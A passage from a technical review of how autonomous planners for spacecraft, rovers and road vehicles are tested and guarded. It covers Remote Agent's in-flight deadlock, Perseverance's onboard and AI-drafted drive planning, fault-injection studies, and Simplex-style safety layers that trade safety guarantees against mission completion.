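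The single-parameter tests found 104 bugs, and the all-pairs tests found another 25. A further 64 turned up in other tests or by chance during development. Running and analysing 289 cases took six work-weeks. The computers needed about half a day of that, and people spent the rest updating the tests after software changes and working out why cases had failed.

All-pairs testing can miss a bug that appears only when three parameters have particular values. One such bug depended on how long the ion engine took to start, how soon the next period for taking navigation pictures began, and how long the turn to the first asteroid lasted. Developers found it by chance while integrating the system. The tests also missed longer turns, because testers had assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes when some took over an hour.

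A late change to the mission caused more trouble. Most of the tests were variations on a 12-hour scenario and a six-day one. In March 1999, two months before the flight, the project ruled out switching off the camera and limited the ion engine to about 12 hours of thrust, so the team compressed the six days into two. This removed the slack between activities, so the planner had to undo earlier choices and try others, and it sometimes ran out of time. In the terms used for road vehicles, the operational profile changed after most of the testing was over.

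The team redesigned the two-day scenario to avoid the difficult combinations. They then identified 25 start times at which the structure of the plan would change and tested 88 cases at or around them. These tests found two more bugs and indicated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible start times. The team wrote a procedure for continuing the experiment if that happened.

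Testers tested Remote Agent as a whole on several kinds of computer. The least realistic ran up to seven times faster than real time, while one of the most realistic allowed only ten tests in four weeks. Nayak and colleagues report that the tests on the simpler computers exposed over 800 bugs in six months. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report 100 to 200 in 18 months in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, so the two counts probably cover different things.

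As the flight approached, a review board became less willing to approve bug fixes. It rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes overall, but 6 of the last 10. Each fix would have replaced software that had passed several rounds of tests with software that had not, and there was no time to repeat all the tests. The team often preferred to keep a known bug and restrict the scenario so that the flight would not trigger it.

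### The deadlock in flight

An unrelated fault put Deep Space 1 into safe mode, a protective standby state, on 6 May. This left only one week for the experiment, so the project skipped the 12-hour scenario it had planned as a first trial. Remote Agent took control at 11:04 Pacific time on Monday 17 May. Its planner searched for the first plan in a different order from the one engineers had seen on the ground. They later found that a file of asteroid goals on the spacecraft differed from the copy on a test computer, so the planner had solved a slightly different problem and its plan was correct.

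The scenario then ran normally through the night. Remote Agent responded to a simulated camera fault by making a new plan, took navigation pictures and started the ion engine. At about 7:00 on Tuesday morning, controllers noticed that Remote Agent had not commanded the engine to stop when it should have. The executive was stuck, although the rest of Remote Agent still worked and the spacecraft was in no apparent danger. Controllers used the executive's low-level commands to collect more information and then ended the run, which had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives.

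The cause was a deadlock between two threads, which are parts of a program that run concurrently. Each thread waited for signals from the other. The faulty code worked in this order:

1. The thread checks a counter to see whether a new signal has arrived.
2. If the counter has not changed, the thread goes to sleep until the next signal.
3. When a signal wakes it, the thread continues and sends a signal to the other thread.

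If a signal arrives after the check but before the thread sleeps, the thread misses it. It then sleeps until another signal arrives, but the other thread sends one only after the sleeping thread responds, so both wait forever. The usual fix is a *critical section*, which prevents other threads from running between the check and the sleep.

The fault stopped the mission without threatening the spacecraft. This is similar to the case of the delivery vehicle stuck behind a parked van, but here the two components that blocked each other were both inside the mission layer. A shut-off command could end the experiment but could not resume the plan.

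The team had found the missing critical section by late Tuesday afternoon. Within about 10 hours, they designed and tested a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives. They also wrote a patch, but the project refused to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was unlikely to recur in six hours. Remote Agent therefore flew again on Friday with a known bug. This time some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, and Remote Agent correctly stopped trying to start it. The deadlock did not recur, and the run achieved the remaining objectives.

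*Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), describes one of the faults that the team simulated during the flight. A thruster appeared to be stuck off, and Remote Agent switched to a different set of thrusters. The title is accurate, but each objective was a capability that the software had to demonstrate, such as replanning after a failure. The two-day mission did not run to its end without intervention, so the flight failed by that measure.

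### What a separate team found

In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues applied model checking to part of the executive. They worked in a software engineering group separate from the programmers, but at NASA's Ames Research Center, which had developed Remote Agent jointly with JPL.

They reduced about 3,000 lines of the program to a 500-line model and set two requirements. A task must release everything it has reserved before it ends, and it must stop if a condition it relies on breaks. The model checker found five errors, one of which only wasted time by running code twice. The other four were concurrency errors, which appear only when tasks run in a certain order. The developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found them.

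One of the four errors was in a program that watched for broken conditions. The program checked its counters and went to sleep if they had not changed, so it missed any condition that broke between the check and the sleep. Havelund and colleagues suggested enclosing the two steps in a critical section. The same mistake, in a different part of the code, caused the deadlock that stopped the spacecraft's executive in 1999.

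The first analysis could not have found that second instance because programmers wrote the code after the analysis had ended. The analysis was also meant to evaluate model checking as a technique, and the reviewers were not asked to check all of Remote Agent and lacked the resources to do so. Fixing the reported errors did not prevent the same kind of error in later code, though searching that code for the known pattern might have caught it.

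After the flight, the group at Ames tried to find out whether its methods could have caught the deadlock beforehand. The developers handed over the source code on Friday without revealing where the error was. Some of the group read the code, picked out about 700 suspicious lines and passed them to colleagues on Saturday without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning, the colleagues had built a simplified model in Java, and the model checker had found the same deadlock that occurred in flight.

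This is good evidence that model checking can find such an error, though the group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and members of both subgroups recognised the pattern from 1997. By then the developers had diagnosed the deadlock from flight data, so the exercise did not affect the recovery.

The time needed to build a model limited how much code the reviewers could cover. In 1997, building the model took about 12 person-weeks, while each run of the checker took at most 20 seconds. The reviewers also simplified the program by hand without proving that their simplifications preserved every error. The errors they found were real, but a run that found none would not have shown that the program was free of errors.

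### The Autonomous Sciencecraft

Remote Agent flew for a few days as an experiment, but the Autonomous Sciencecraft ran on the satellite Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) long enough to become part of its operations. The software analysed images on board and could aim the satellite at a target again if it detected something of scientific interest, such as an erupting volcano. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues date the start of onboard operational testing to 2003, and JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* describes the software as operating on EO-1 since January 2004.

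A planner called CASPER chose the satellite's activities. Below it, an executive called SCL turned them into detailed commands and sent these to the conventional flight software. The developers built redundant safeguards into these layers so that an error in the planner would be less likely to harm the satellite. They also reviewed the planner's model of the spacecraft before flight, looking for safety risks and a way to reduce each one. The design therefore did not depend on a single checker. The mission could still lose a picture if a lower layer blocked a planner error.

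*In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports that CASPER's developers tested it with normal, extreme and random parameter values, and also ran a set of tests that varied the environment during execution. Extreme values are good at exposing limits that programmers have overlooked, and random values can reveal combinations that no tester would think of.

Several anomalies still occurred during flight tests, and the developers changed the system to prevent them from recurring. An experiment lasting a few days allows little time for such changes, but on EO-1, engineers could find a problem in orbit, correct it and continue the same mission.

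### Perseverance's onboard planner

An onboard planner has routinely controlled the schedule of the Mars rover Perseverance since 5 October 2023. Earlier rovers followed a fixed timetable that operators wrote on Earth. To avoid draining the battery, operators allowed generous margins, and activities on the rover Curiosity took 28% less time than predicted on average. Perseverance's operators now send a list of activities with priorities, permitted times and other constraints. The planner decides when each activity runs, when the rover sleeps, and when to heat its instruments and motors.

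The planner places activities one at a time in order of priority and never moves one it has already placed. If a drive takes the only period with enough battery charge, a less important task must go elsewhere in the schedule or be dropped. This can produce a worse schedule than a full search, but it saves scarce computing time and avoids the repeated backtracking that could make Remote Agent's planner run out of time. A second program adjusts the schedule during the day, for instance by starting an activity sooner when the previous one finishes early.

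According to JPL (2025), development started in 2016 and the test campaign in October 2021. Parjan and Gaines divided 154 requirements among 32 groups of tests. Test engineers discussed the proposed tests with the programmers, ran most of the tests in a software simulator at six times real speed, and presented the results to the test team's leaders for approval. When the simulator was not accurate enough, particularly for heating, they used computers more similar to the rover's hardware.

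In one test, a tester forced activity A to fail to see how far the failure would spread through the plan. Activity C could start only if A had succeeded and B had finished. Activity D could start if C had finished or had never entered the schedule, and E depended on D in the same way. The planner dropped C but still ran D and E, so one failed activity need not cancel the rest of the rover's plan for the day. The result depends on how operators write the conditions. In other tests, a stricter condition made the planner drop the later activity too.

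The campaign found 57 anomalies, and several of the critical ones were in heating control. Engineers fixed some anomalies in the software and handled others with new rules for operators. Such rules leave the faulty behaviour in the program and rely on people to avoid triggering it. Remote Agent's team took the same approach when it restricted its scenarios.

Unlike Remote Agent's team, Perseverance's testers could also draw on more than a year of operations on Mars. They converted real plans from between the rover's 100th and 600th Martian days and ran them in simulation with the new planner in control. These plans represented common cases much better than values chosen by intuition. However, people had written them for the old, fixed timetable, and operators might request different activities once the rover could adjust its own schedule.

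*Rollout of the Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025) describes how JPL introduced the planner in stages. An early benefit was a drive that went 70 metres further than predicted and freed a whole day for other work. By December 2025, the planner had handled over 400 plans covering more than 700 Martian days, carried out over 12,000 activities and driven the rover more than 20 kilometres, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026). It revised its schedule 16 times a day on average, so it routinely changed the plan in response to events.

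### Drives planned by a generative model

Perseverance's onboard planner decides when the rover drives. In December 2025, JPL tested generative AI for choosing where the rover should go. Human planners normally do this by studying the terrain and marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For two drives, Anthropic's Claude models marked the waypoints instead, using orbital images and terrain slope data. The models ran on Earth, which left time to check the routes before sending them to the rover.

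JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports drives of 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Before each drive, engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation predicted the rover's position and checked the route for hazards.

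JPL says the model created the route without input from human route planners, but this applies only to the draft. According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers reviewed the draft and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level images that the model had not seen showed sand ripples more clearly than the orbital images, and the drivers divided the route there more finely. Neither account lists all the changes, and Anthropic has an interest in presenting them as small.

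The ripples also show why simulating many variables does not guarantee a good route. A simulation that uses the same terrain data as the planner will miss the same hazards. The engineers caught the ripples because they had another source of information. Sand is a serious concern for the mission because the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

Perseverance retained some control over its path during the drives. Its AutoNav system steers around obstacles between waypoints, although it can view terrain only from the rover's position and cannot plan far ahead. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover comparing several possible paths in front of it. Neither account covers which other onboard protections were active or how often AutoNav had to leave the straight line between waypoints. That frequency would be useful as a rough equivalent of the override rate.

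### Comparing what the records reveal

Remote Agent deadlocked in flight, a class of fault that over 300 hours of system-level testing had missed. By the 3/n bound, 300 hours without a deadlock show with 95% confidence only that deadlocks occur less than once per 100 hours. At a rate of one per 100 hours, a two-day run would have a 38% chance of deadlocking. This calculation assumes that conditions in the ground tests matched those in flight. Havelund and colleagues explain that the order in which tasks run is highly sensitive to the operating environment, including what else the computer is doing, so more hours on the same test computers might not have exposed the fault.

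Remote Agent deadlocked once in about 26 hours of operation, which is too little data to estimate precisely how often the deadlock would recur. At 95% confidence, the rate could be anywhere from roughly one per 1,000 hours to one per 5 hours. The exact rate mattered less to the engineers than the cause, because knowing the cause let them look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. The planner showed no faults in flight, but Smith and colleagues still had no objective measure of its reliability.

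Perseverance's onboard planner has a record long enough to support a useful estimate. If the planner caused no failures in its first 400 plans, the upper bound on its failure probability would be about 0.75% per plan. Chien's totals count completed work rather than failures, so they do not show whether the planner caused any. The record also spans several versions of the planner, which gained new functions during the two years covered.

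Two successful drives are weak evidence that a route planner is reliable, because the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is still about 78%. That bound applies to the whole process, including the engineers' corrections and AutoNav, since the rover never drove the unedited routes. To measure the model by itself, JPL could keep every draft, run it in simulation before anyone corrects it, and compare it with a human planner's draft for the same terrain.

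## Experiments that inject faults into the mission layer

Flight records contain few failures because engineers test a planner for months before they let it fly. Fault injection lets researchers cause failures deliberately. They can make a planner skip a delivery stop, or delete a parked van from its list of obstacles, and then record whether the vehicle stays safe and whether it finishes the mission. The results show what happens after a fault but not how often that fault occurs, so the success rate in such an experiment does not predict the success rate in ordinary service.

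The effect of a fault depends on where it enters the software. In *MAVFI* (2021), researchers flipped one bit per flight in the software of a small drone. Errors in planning and control did more damage than errors in perception, because a wrong speed or heading can lead directly to a detour or a crash. They lengthened flights by up to 57.3% and lowered the success rate by up to 8%, so their main effect was delay. Unlike the momentary error from a flipped bit, however, a design fault may make a planner repeat the same mistake for the whole mission.

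### Safe commands that lose the mission

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Chieh Tsai and Salim Hariri corrupt the planner's high-level commands but not the sensors or steering. They define a mission by its checkpoints, goal, restricted regions, and remaining fuel budget. For the delivery vehicle, the checkpoint might be a shop where it collects a parcel, the goal a customer's street, and the restricted region a pedestrian zone. Driving past the shop at a sensible speed breaks no safety rule, but the mission fails if the vehicle then lacks the charge to turn back.

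Their monitor simulates each command before the vehicle carries it out. At every step up to a horizon of H steps, it checks two conditions:

- Platform safety: the vehicle keeps a minimum distance from others, a minimum time to collision, and a minimum margin from the edge of the road.
- Mission feasibility: the vehicle can still visit its remaining checkpoints and reach the goal within the budget, without entering a restricted region.

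If a predicted step fails either condition, the monitor rejects the command. A fallback controller then follows the lane at reduced speed.

Tsai and Hariri tested the monitor in highway-env, a simple driving simulator. The faults they injected made the planner bypass checkpoints, drive into restricted regions, or waste too much of the budget to finish. Some faults persisted and others partly cleared up. They tested each method on the same traffic, layouts and fault schedules in 108 runs.

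| Method | Mission success | Runs where it detected infeasibility | Runs entering a restricted region | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No run-time assurance | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Mission monitor, current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Platform safety monitor with prediction | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| ORCA collision avoidance | 40% | 0% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Simplex | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
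| Mission monitor with prediction | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proposed the design behind the Simplex baseline, which protects a driving controller trained by deep reinforcement learning. ORCA lets moving robots avoid one another. Neither receives information about checkpoints, restricted regions or budgets, so their detection rates were necessarily zero. The experiment also estimates how much this omission reduces the share of runs completed. With the same faults, that share was 29 percentage points higher for a monitor that also checked the mission than for Simplex.

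#### Detecting the problem too late

The monitor that checked only the current state detected infeasibility in 41% of runs and intervened about 30 times per run, yet success stayed at 44%. Tsai and Hariri explain that it often intervened after the mission had become much harder to complete.

Suppose the delivery vehicle has enough charge for 10 kilometres and needs 8 to collect and deliver its parcel, but the planner sends it in the wrong direction. After x kilometres, the vehicle has charge for 10 − x kilometres but needs 8 + x, so the mission becomes impossible once x exceeds 1. A monitor that checks only current feasibility raises no alarm before that point, and by then rejecting the next command is too late to save the mission. A monitor that predicts half a kilometre ahead rejects the command at 0.5 kilometres, when the vehicle still has 1 kilometre of charge to spare.

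A monitor that checks only the current position can report that the vehicle is inside a restricted region, but cannot keep it out. In the experiment, prediction halved the share of runs that entered a restricted region, while checking only the current state barely changed it.

Tsai and Hariri also varied the horizon. With H = 1, the monitor detected future infeasibility in 97% of runs but completed only 52% of missions. With H = 4, detection fell to 86%, while success rose to 72% and the number of fallbacks dropped from 16.8 to 5.2 per run. Looking further ahead added almost nothing. Detection probably fell because a monitor that intervenes early prevents some of the situations that a late one detects. A developer who chose a monitor by its detection rate would therefore pick the wrong one here. (This test appears to count detections differently from the main comparison, so the two sets of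 detection rates are not comparable.)

The predictive monitor still failed in about 30 runs, and the fallback had intervened in all of them. Tsai and Hariri classify 24 as failures of platform safety and 6 as violations of a restricted region. They attribute the failures, most of which happened in dense traffic, more to a fallback too weak to recover than to the monitor missing the problem. But the general safety proof requires a fallback that is safe from every state in the envelope, and this one evidently was not. The safety layer to which the framework adds its mission check would therefore need more work.

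#### How far the gain carries over

If all 108 runs were independent, the 29-point gain would have a margin of error of about 13 points. But the runs came from three random seeds, three checkpoint layouts and two versions of each fault, which makes 18 combinations of six runs each. If all six runs in each combination succeeded or failed together, the 108 runs would amount to only 18 independent ones, and the margin would grow to about 31 points. Every method faced the same schedules, so counting the runs whose outcome changed between methods would give a better estimate, but Tsai and Hariri do not report that count.

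They also designed the benchmark, and they activated faults near checkpoints, near the borders of restricted regions and where the budget was tight. Faults in these places test the monitor efficiently but make the results unrepresentative of ordinary missions. All the injected faults were in the commands, so the experiment does not test what happens if the monitor's map is out of date or its fuel gauge is wrong.

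In service, the monitor must also avoid ruining fault-free missions. Suppose 1% of real missions contain a fault of the kind in the benchmark. Saving an extra 29% of those raises overall success by 0.29 percentage points. If the monitor ruined 3 of every 1,000 fault-free missions, it would cancel that gain.

There is little evidence on whether rejecting feasible commands makes missions fail. In runs without injected faults, the monitor with a horizon of H = 4 rejected 8% of feasible commands, and 83% of missions succeeded. The success rates at all horizons are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that there were only six runs at each. Five successes in six runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 36% to over 99%. There are no matching runs without the monitor, so the monitor may not have caused the failures.

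The planner in the main experiment followed fixed rules. Tsai and Hariri also ran a small pilot with a neural network trained to drive on a highway, using 36 runs per method. The network completed 28% of missions alone, 25% with a platform safety layer and 75% with the mission monitor. The network's low score on its own is unsurprising because its training had not included checkpoints or budgets. The pilot shows that the monitor can improve on a learned controller's commands, but a planner trained for the mission might make subtler mistakes.

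### Overrides that end the mission

A safety layer can also cause the mission to fail by intervening. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) designed a safety layer for one dangerous fault, in which the learned perception software fails to detect that an obstacle exists. They found this pattern in investigation reports on four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In one, the car did not detect a white semi-trailer in its path. In another, the perception system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and eventually ignored her.

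Their mission layer is Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The safety layer has its own obstacle detector, a geometric program that looks for sudden changes of angle between neighbouring LiDAR readings. Each time either layer updates its list of obstacles, the safety layer does the following:

1. It takes each obstacle on its own list and checks whether the mission layer has detected it too.
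2. If the mission layer has detected the obstacle, the safety layer does nothing about it.
3. If the mission layer has missed it, the safety layer works out whether the vehicle could hit it in the time needed to stop, and brakes if so.

The safety detector can be simple because it does not classify obstacles. To avoid a collision, a vehicle only has to stay out of the space they occupy, whether that space holds a van or two cyclists.

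If a deer jumps into the road and Apollo fails to detect it, the safety layer brakes. Once Apollo detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the vehicle then hits the animal. Bansal and colleagues defend this because hitting a deer may be better than swerving into another car, and their safety layer cannot determine which is worse. The safety layer's guarantee therefore doesn't cover a planner that detects a van and drives into it anyway.

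#### The price of a guarantee

The geometric detector is certain to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. A tall obstacle is thus certain to be detected from farther away than a low one. This distance limits how fast the vehicle may drive. If the brakes slow it at a rate a, the computer takes at most L seconds to respond, and the vehicle must stop within a distance D, its maximum safe speed is

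v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

In the simulations, a was 7.5 metres per second squared and L was 0.01 seconds, so the limit was 17.71 metres per second (64 kilometres per hour), with a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The LiDAR had a range of 100 metres, but the proof guarantees detection of the back of a car, taken as 0.75 metres high, over only about a fifth of that range. If the guarantee covered the full range, the limit would be about 139 kilometres per hour with the same brakes. The limit has to apply on every journey, including those without a fault.

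Bansal and colleagues checked the detector on recordings from Waymo's vehicles. In 16 clear-weather scenes, 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison flagged 163 as possible misses, but manual inspection traced all of them to inaccurate labels or to one vehicle that the program had divided into two boxes. If the 7,565 obstacles were independent trials, the absence of misses would give a 3/n bound of about 0.04% on the miss rate. The true bound is weaker because the same obstacle can appear in many consecutive images. The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground but not the later steps that filter out false alarms.

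The researchers then ran 2,400 simulations with a stationary vehicle ahead, varying the speed and distance. In one third of the runs, Apollo drove alone. In another third, the brakes came on from the start, which gave the best possible safety outcome. In the rest, the researchers removed the obstacle from the list that Apollo sent to the safety layer. Below the speed limit, the safety layer did as well as braking from the start, so braking could not have prevented the remaining collisions. Above the limit, the safety layer had more collisions than braking from the start.

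The vehicle's mission was to pass the obstacle, and Bansal and colleagues count a safe stop as meeting the safety requirement but failing the mission. With the fault present, the vehicle abandoned its mission by design. When they ran Apollo with the safety layer and no injected fault, and the obstacle was in the next lane, the vehicle braked slightly more than usual as it passed but otherwise drove normally.

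#### Landing an air taxi

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapted the design to an air taxi that descends vertically. The fallback is to stop and hover. The maximum safe speed again depends on how quickly the vehicle can slow down, and the original design requires engineers to assume the worst case. Here that was a strong wind, a full load and two failed engines, which left a deceleration of only 1.34 metres per second squared.

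Bansal and colleagues instead let the flight controller estimate the available deceleration during the descent. The safety layer stores recent estimates and uses the lowest. In moderate wind, the average was 4.25 metres per second squared, and the simulated aircraft landed from 100 metres in 34.2% less time. The aircraft did not hit anything in any of the tests.

The improvement weakens the guarantee. If a gust suddenly reduces the available deceleration, the speed limit falls immediately, but the aircraft needs time to slow down. Until it has slowed, it may be unable to stop before an obstacle that has just come within LiDAR range. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this brief unsafe state and argue that a collision would require several unlikely conditions at the same time.

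When the researchers put an obstacle in the landing path, the aircraft stopped above it and hovered. It could continue if the obstacle moved or the mission layer detected it, but otherwise it needed help from a person. They describe the safety layer as verifiably fail-safe but only "best-effort fail-operational". They did not build a mission layer, and treated every obstacle in the safety layer's output as one that a mission layer had missed. The 34.2% comes from comparing two versions of the safety layer on an unobstructed landing, so it does not show how much longer a landing takes with the safety layer than without one. The tests also do not show how often a real planner would resume its landing.

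### Letting the two layers cooperate

*Synergistic Simplex*, by several of the same researchers, is intended to reduce the number of missions that end in a stop. It adds a link in each direction between the safety layer and the mission layer.

With the first link, a rejected command no longer triggers the brakes immediately. The safety layer sends the planner the violated constraint, such as the position of a van that the mission layer missed, and a request for a new command. If the new command passes the same check, the vehicle executes it. If not, the safety layer brakes. The paper proves by the usual argument that the vehicle remains safe in either case.

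This could free a delivery vehicle whose planner would otherwise keep proposing the same rejected command. But the planner has to respond in time. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second covers 7.5 metres while its planner spends half a second on a new route. The theorem covers the choice of a command in a single state and does not include this delay, so engineers would have to allow for it separately.

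#### Using information from an untrusted layer

The second link lets the safety layer use some of the mission layer's output. Perception Simplex has no information about lanes and may brake for a van that is safely parked in the next lane. The mission layer detects lanes, but safety standards normally keep unverified information out of a safety layer, because a mistake in the mission layer could otherwise disable the protection against it.

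*Synergistic Simplex* allows the safety layer to use a mission-layer output only if the function that produces it is independent of the function the safety layer guards. Two functions are independent if neither receives information from the other, directly or indirectly. The paper treats lane detection as independent of obstacle detection, so the safety layer can use the detected lanes to decide how to respond to an obstacle the mission layer missed. It brakes if the obstacle is in the vehicle's lane, releases the accelerator if it is in the next lane, and ignores it if it is farther away.

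To see the effect on safety, let f₁ be the probability that a lane-detection fault leads directly to a dangerous command, and f₂ the same probability for an obstacle-detection fault. Let f₃ be the probability that a lane-detection fault also misleads the safety layer. The probability of a dangerous outcome then depends on which functions have failed:

| Faulty function | No safety layer | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
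|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection | f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection | f₁ | f₁ | f₁ |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁ | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |

The Perception Simplex guarantee covers only a vehicle whose obstacle detection fails while everything else works. The row for that case still has a zero under the new design, so the link preserves the guarantee.

The risk increases when both functions fail. If f₁ is 10%, f₂ is 50% and f₃ is 20%, the probability of a dangerous outcome is 55% with no safety layer, 10% with Perception Simplex and 19% with the new design. For example, the mission layer may miss a van in the vehicle's lane and also place the lane boundary too far to one side. The safety layer detects the van but assigns it to the next lane, so it releases the accelerator when it should brake.

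*Synergistic Simplex* defends the link by comparing lane detection to brakes. It argues that every Simplex design assumes working brakes, and that a car that cannot find its lane is dangerous with or without the link. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Perception Simplex can still brake for the van when lane detection fails, whereas no safety layer can stop a car whose brakes have failed. The paper also claims that the link introduces no new failure modes relative to Perception Simplex, which is hard to reconcile with the extra term in its equations.

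The paper's definition of independence also allows common-cause failures. Suppose lane detection fails in 1% of all scenes but in 30% of the scenes where obstacle detection fails, perhaps because snow degrades both. The guarantee then applies to only 70% of obstacle-detection faults. In the experiments, both outputs came from a single driving model using the same camera and LiDAR data. Engineers who want to use such a link would have to measure how often the two functions fail together.

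#### Why upstream information is not allowed

A function is upstream of obstacle detection if obstacle detection uses its output. Suppose the mission layer cleans the LiDAR data before it searches for obstacles, and the cleaning program deletes a van. The mission layer then misses the van, but Perception Simplex still detects it because its safety layer uses the original data.

If the safety layer used the cleaned data to save time, one error could mislead both layers. Let f₃ in the notation above now be the probability that the cleaning fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of a dangerous outcome then rises from 0 to f₂f₃, which is 10% if f₂ is 50% and f₃ is 20%. This breaks the guarantee, which is supposed to hold for any missed obstacle, whatever the cause. *Synergistic Simplex* therefore prohibits the safety layer from using upstream information.

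The paper also excludes functions that come after obstacle detection, such as path planning. Using them would create a loop in which each layer's output affects the other's next input, and the fault model does not cover loops.

### How many missions the cooperation saved

The researchers tested the link from the mission layer to the safety layer in CARLA, a driving simulator, using the learned driving model TransFuser++. They recorded the model's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, to imitate a car that has failed to detect it. Every safety design therefore received the same faulty commands. They ran each design ten times in each of two scenes, always in clear weather with no other traffic.

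With an obstacle in its own lane, the unguarded car crashed in all ten runs. Perception Simplex and the new design prevented every crash, but no car reached the end of the route, partly because the researchers ended a run as soon as emergency braking had stopped the car. The experiment therefore could not show whether a car would get around the obstacle after stopping.

With the obstacle in the next lane, the car completed all ten runs without a safety layer and seven with the new design. It completed one with Perception Simplex, because that safety layer braked for an obstacle that was not in the way. Successful runs took about 15 seconds with either safety layer and 10.5 seconds without one, partly because the unguarded car exceeded the safe speed limit.

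If the two designs were equally good, a difference as large as one against seven would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The size of the improvement is much less certain, since the 95% interval for seven successes in ten runs is 35% to 93%. All ten runs used the same scene, so they provide little evidence about other roads.

The value of the link depends on how often each scene occurs. Suppose that of every 100 obstacles the mission layer misses, 10 are in the vehicle's lane and 90 are in the next lane. At the rates in the experiment, an unguarded vehicle would complete 90 missions and crash in 10. Perception Simplex would complete 9 and stop in 91, while the new design would complete 63 and stop in 37. Neither safety layer would allow a crash, so counting only collisions would show no difference between them.

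#### Replanning around the missed obstacle

TransFuser++ cannot accept external constraints, so the researchers tested the link to the planner separately, in the nuPlan simulator. The obstacle was again in the vehicle's lane, but this time the safety layer could send the obstacle's position to the planner. The vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs (74%).

The link helped when the planner began its lane change before the vehicle entered the zone where the safety layer would brake. With a slower planner, the same message would arrive too late to prevent the stop. The 95% interval for the completion rate with the link is roughly 59% to 85%. *Synergistic Simplex* gives no completion rate for the same planner without the link, and the zero completions in CARLA are a poor baseline because that experiment used a different simulator and a driving model that could not replan.

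The researchers never ran both links in one vehicle. Their safety results also assume that all sensors work, that lane detection is correct, and that obstacles stand still or move away. The last assumption suits a motorway with a barrier against oncoming traffic better than a delivery round among pedestrians.

### Broken planners and misinformed planners

The planner in the nuPlan runs worked correctly but lacked the position of the obstacle, and once it had that, it could often find a way round. In Tsai and Hariri's experiment, the commands were faulty. If a planner has a persistent fault, explaining why a command was rejected may only produce another bad one. Tsai and Hariri suggest combining their monitor with replanning. The nuPlan result gives some reason to expect this to help when the planner is working from false information, but little when the planner's own logic is at fault. A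 vehicle in that condition needs a second planner, or a simpler mission that its fallback can carry out.

The experiments also count success differently. Tsai and Hariri required a run to pass checkpoints, stay within permitted regions and keep to a budget, whereas *Synergistic Simplex* counted a run as complete if the car reached the end of a short route. A car that drove round the obstacle but missed a delivery stop would therefore have passed. Tsai and Hariri's monitor could not give the planner information about an obstacle the planner had missed, so their results cannot show whether better information would have prevented the 30 failures.

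*BT-Agent* (2026) describes tests of a robot's planning software in which researchers inject faults into the reports from the skills it calls, such as moving to a place or pressing a button. Some of the faulty skills accurately report an error. Others report success although the robot stopped short of its target or never activated the button. A planner that relies on these false reports will continue with a mission that has already failed, and a safety layer won't intervene because no safety limit has been broken. The researchers run the same tasks with and without faults, so they can measure how much each fault reduces performance.

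As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the 29-point gain from mission monitoring or the completion rates for *Synergistic Simplex*. The air-taxi tests repeated the earlier finding that a vehicle below its speed limit avoids collisions, but both results came from overlapping groups at the University of Illinois. A useful replication would test one planner with both kinds of check, send it the reason for each rejection, and inject faults sometimes into its perception and sometimes into its commands. It would also need many fault-free missions to measure how many deliveries the extra checks prevent.

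## How mission capability falls after a fault

In most of the fault-injection experiments above, the vehicle either completed its mission or stopped. Engineers can also design for outcomes in between. After a fault, a delivery vehicle could stop where it is, pull over, finish its round slowly, or switch to a backup part and carry on normally. The more of the mission a response saves, the more of the vehicle must keep working, and the more engineers must test before relying on it.

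| Response | What must still work | What engineers must test |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Brakes | Whether stopping is safe everywhere the vehicle drives |
| Run a failover mission | Steering, brakes and enough sensing to reach the roadside | The backup software, in the traffic and weather where it may have to take over |
| Continue in a degraded mode | Everything the reduced task needs, and a way to detect what the vehicle has lost | The planner, for each set of lost functions |
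| Continue in full on redundant parts | A second set of the failed parts, and the switch to it | The switch, and whether one cause can disable both sets |

Stopping at once is the simplest response, but it suits few machines. One is an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder of German motorways, described in *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017). It drives at no more than 10 kilometres per hour, so with the brakes assumed earlier it would stop in less than a metre. Its designers could use a standstill as the safe state in every situation, which Nolte and colleagues say helped make the project possible. They add that defining a safe state for every situation is difficult for vehicles with a wider range of functions. For example, a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane can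 block the road.

### Failover missions

Koopman and Wagner compare a failover mission to diverting an aircraft. Because the mission is short and simple, little else has time to fail during it, and the backup software that runs it can be much cheaper than a second planner.

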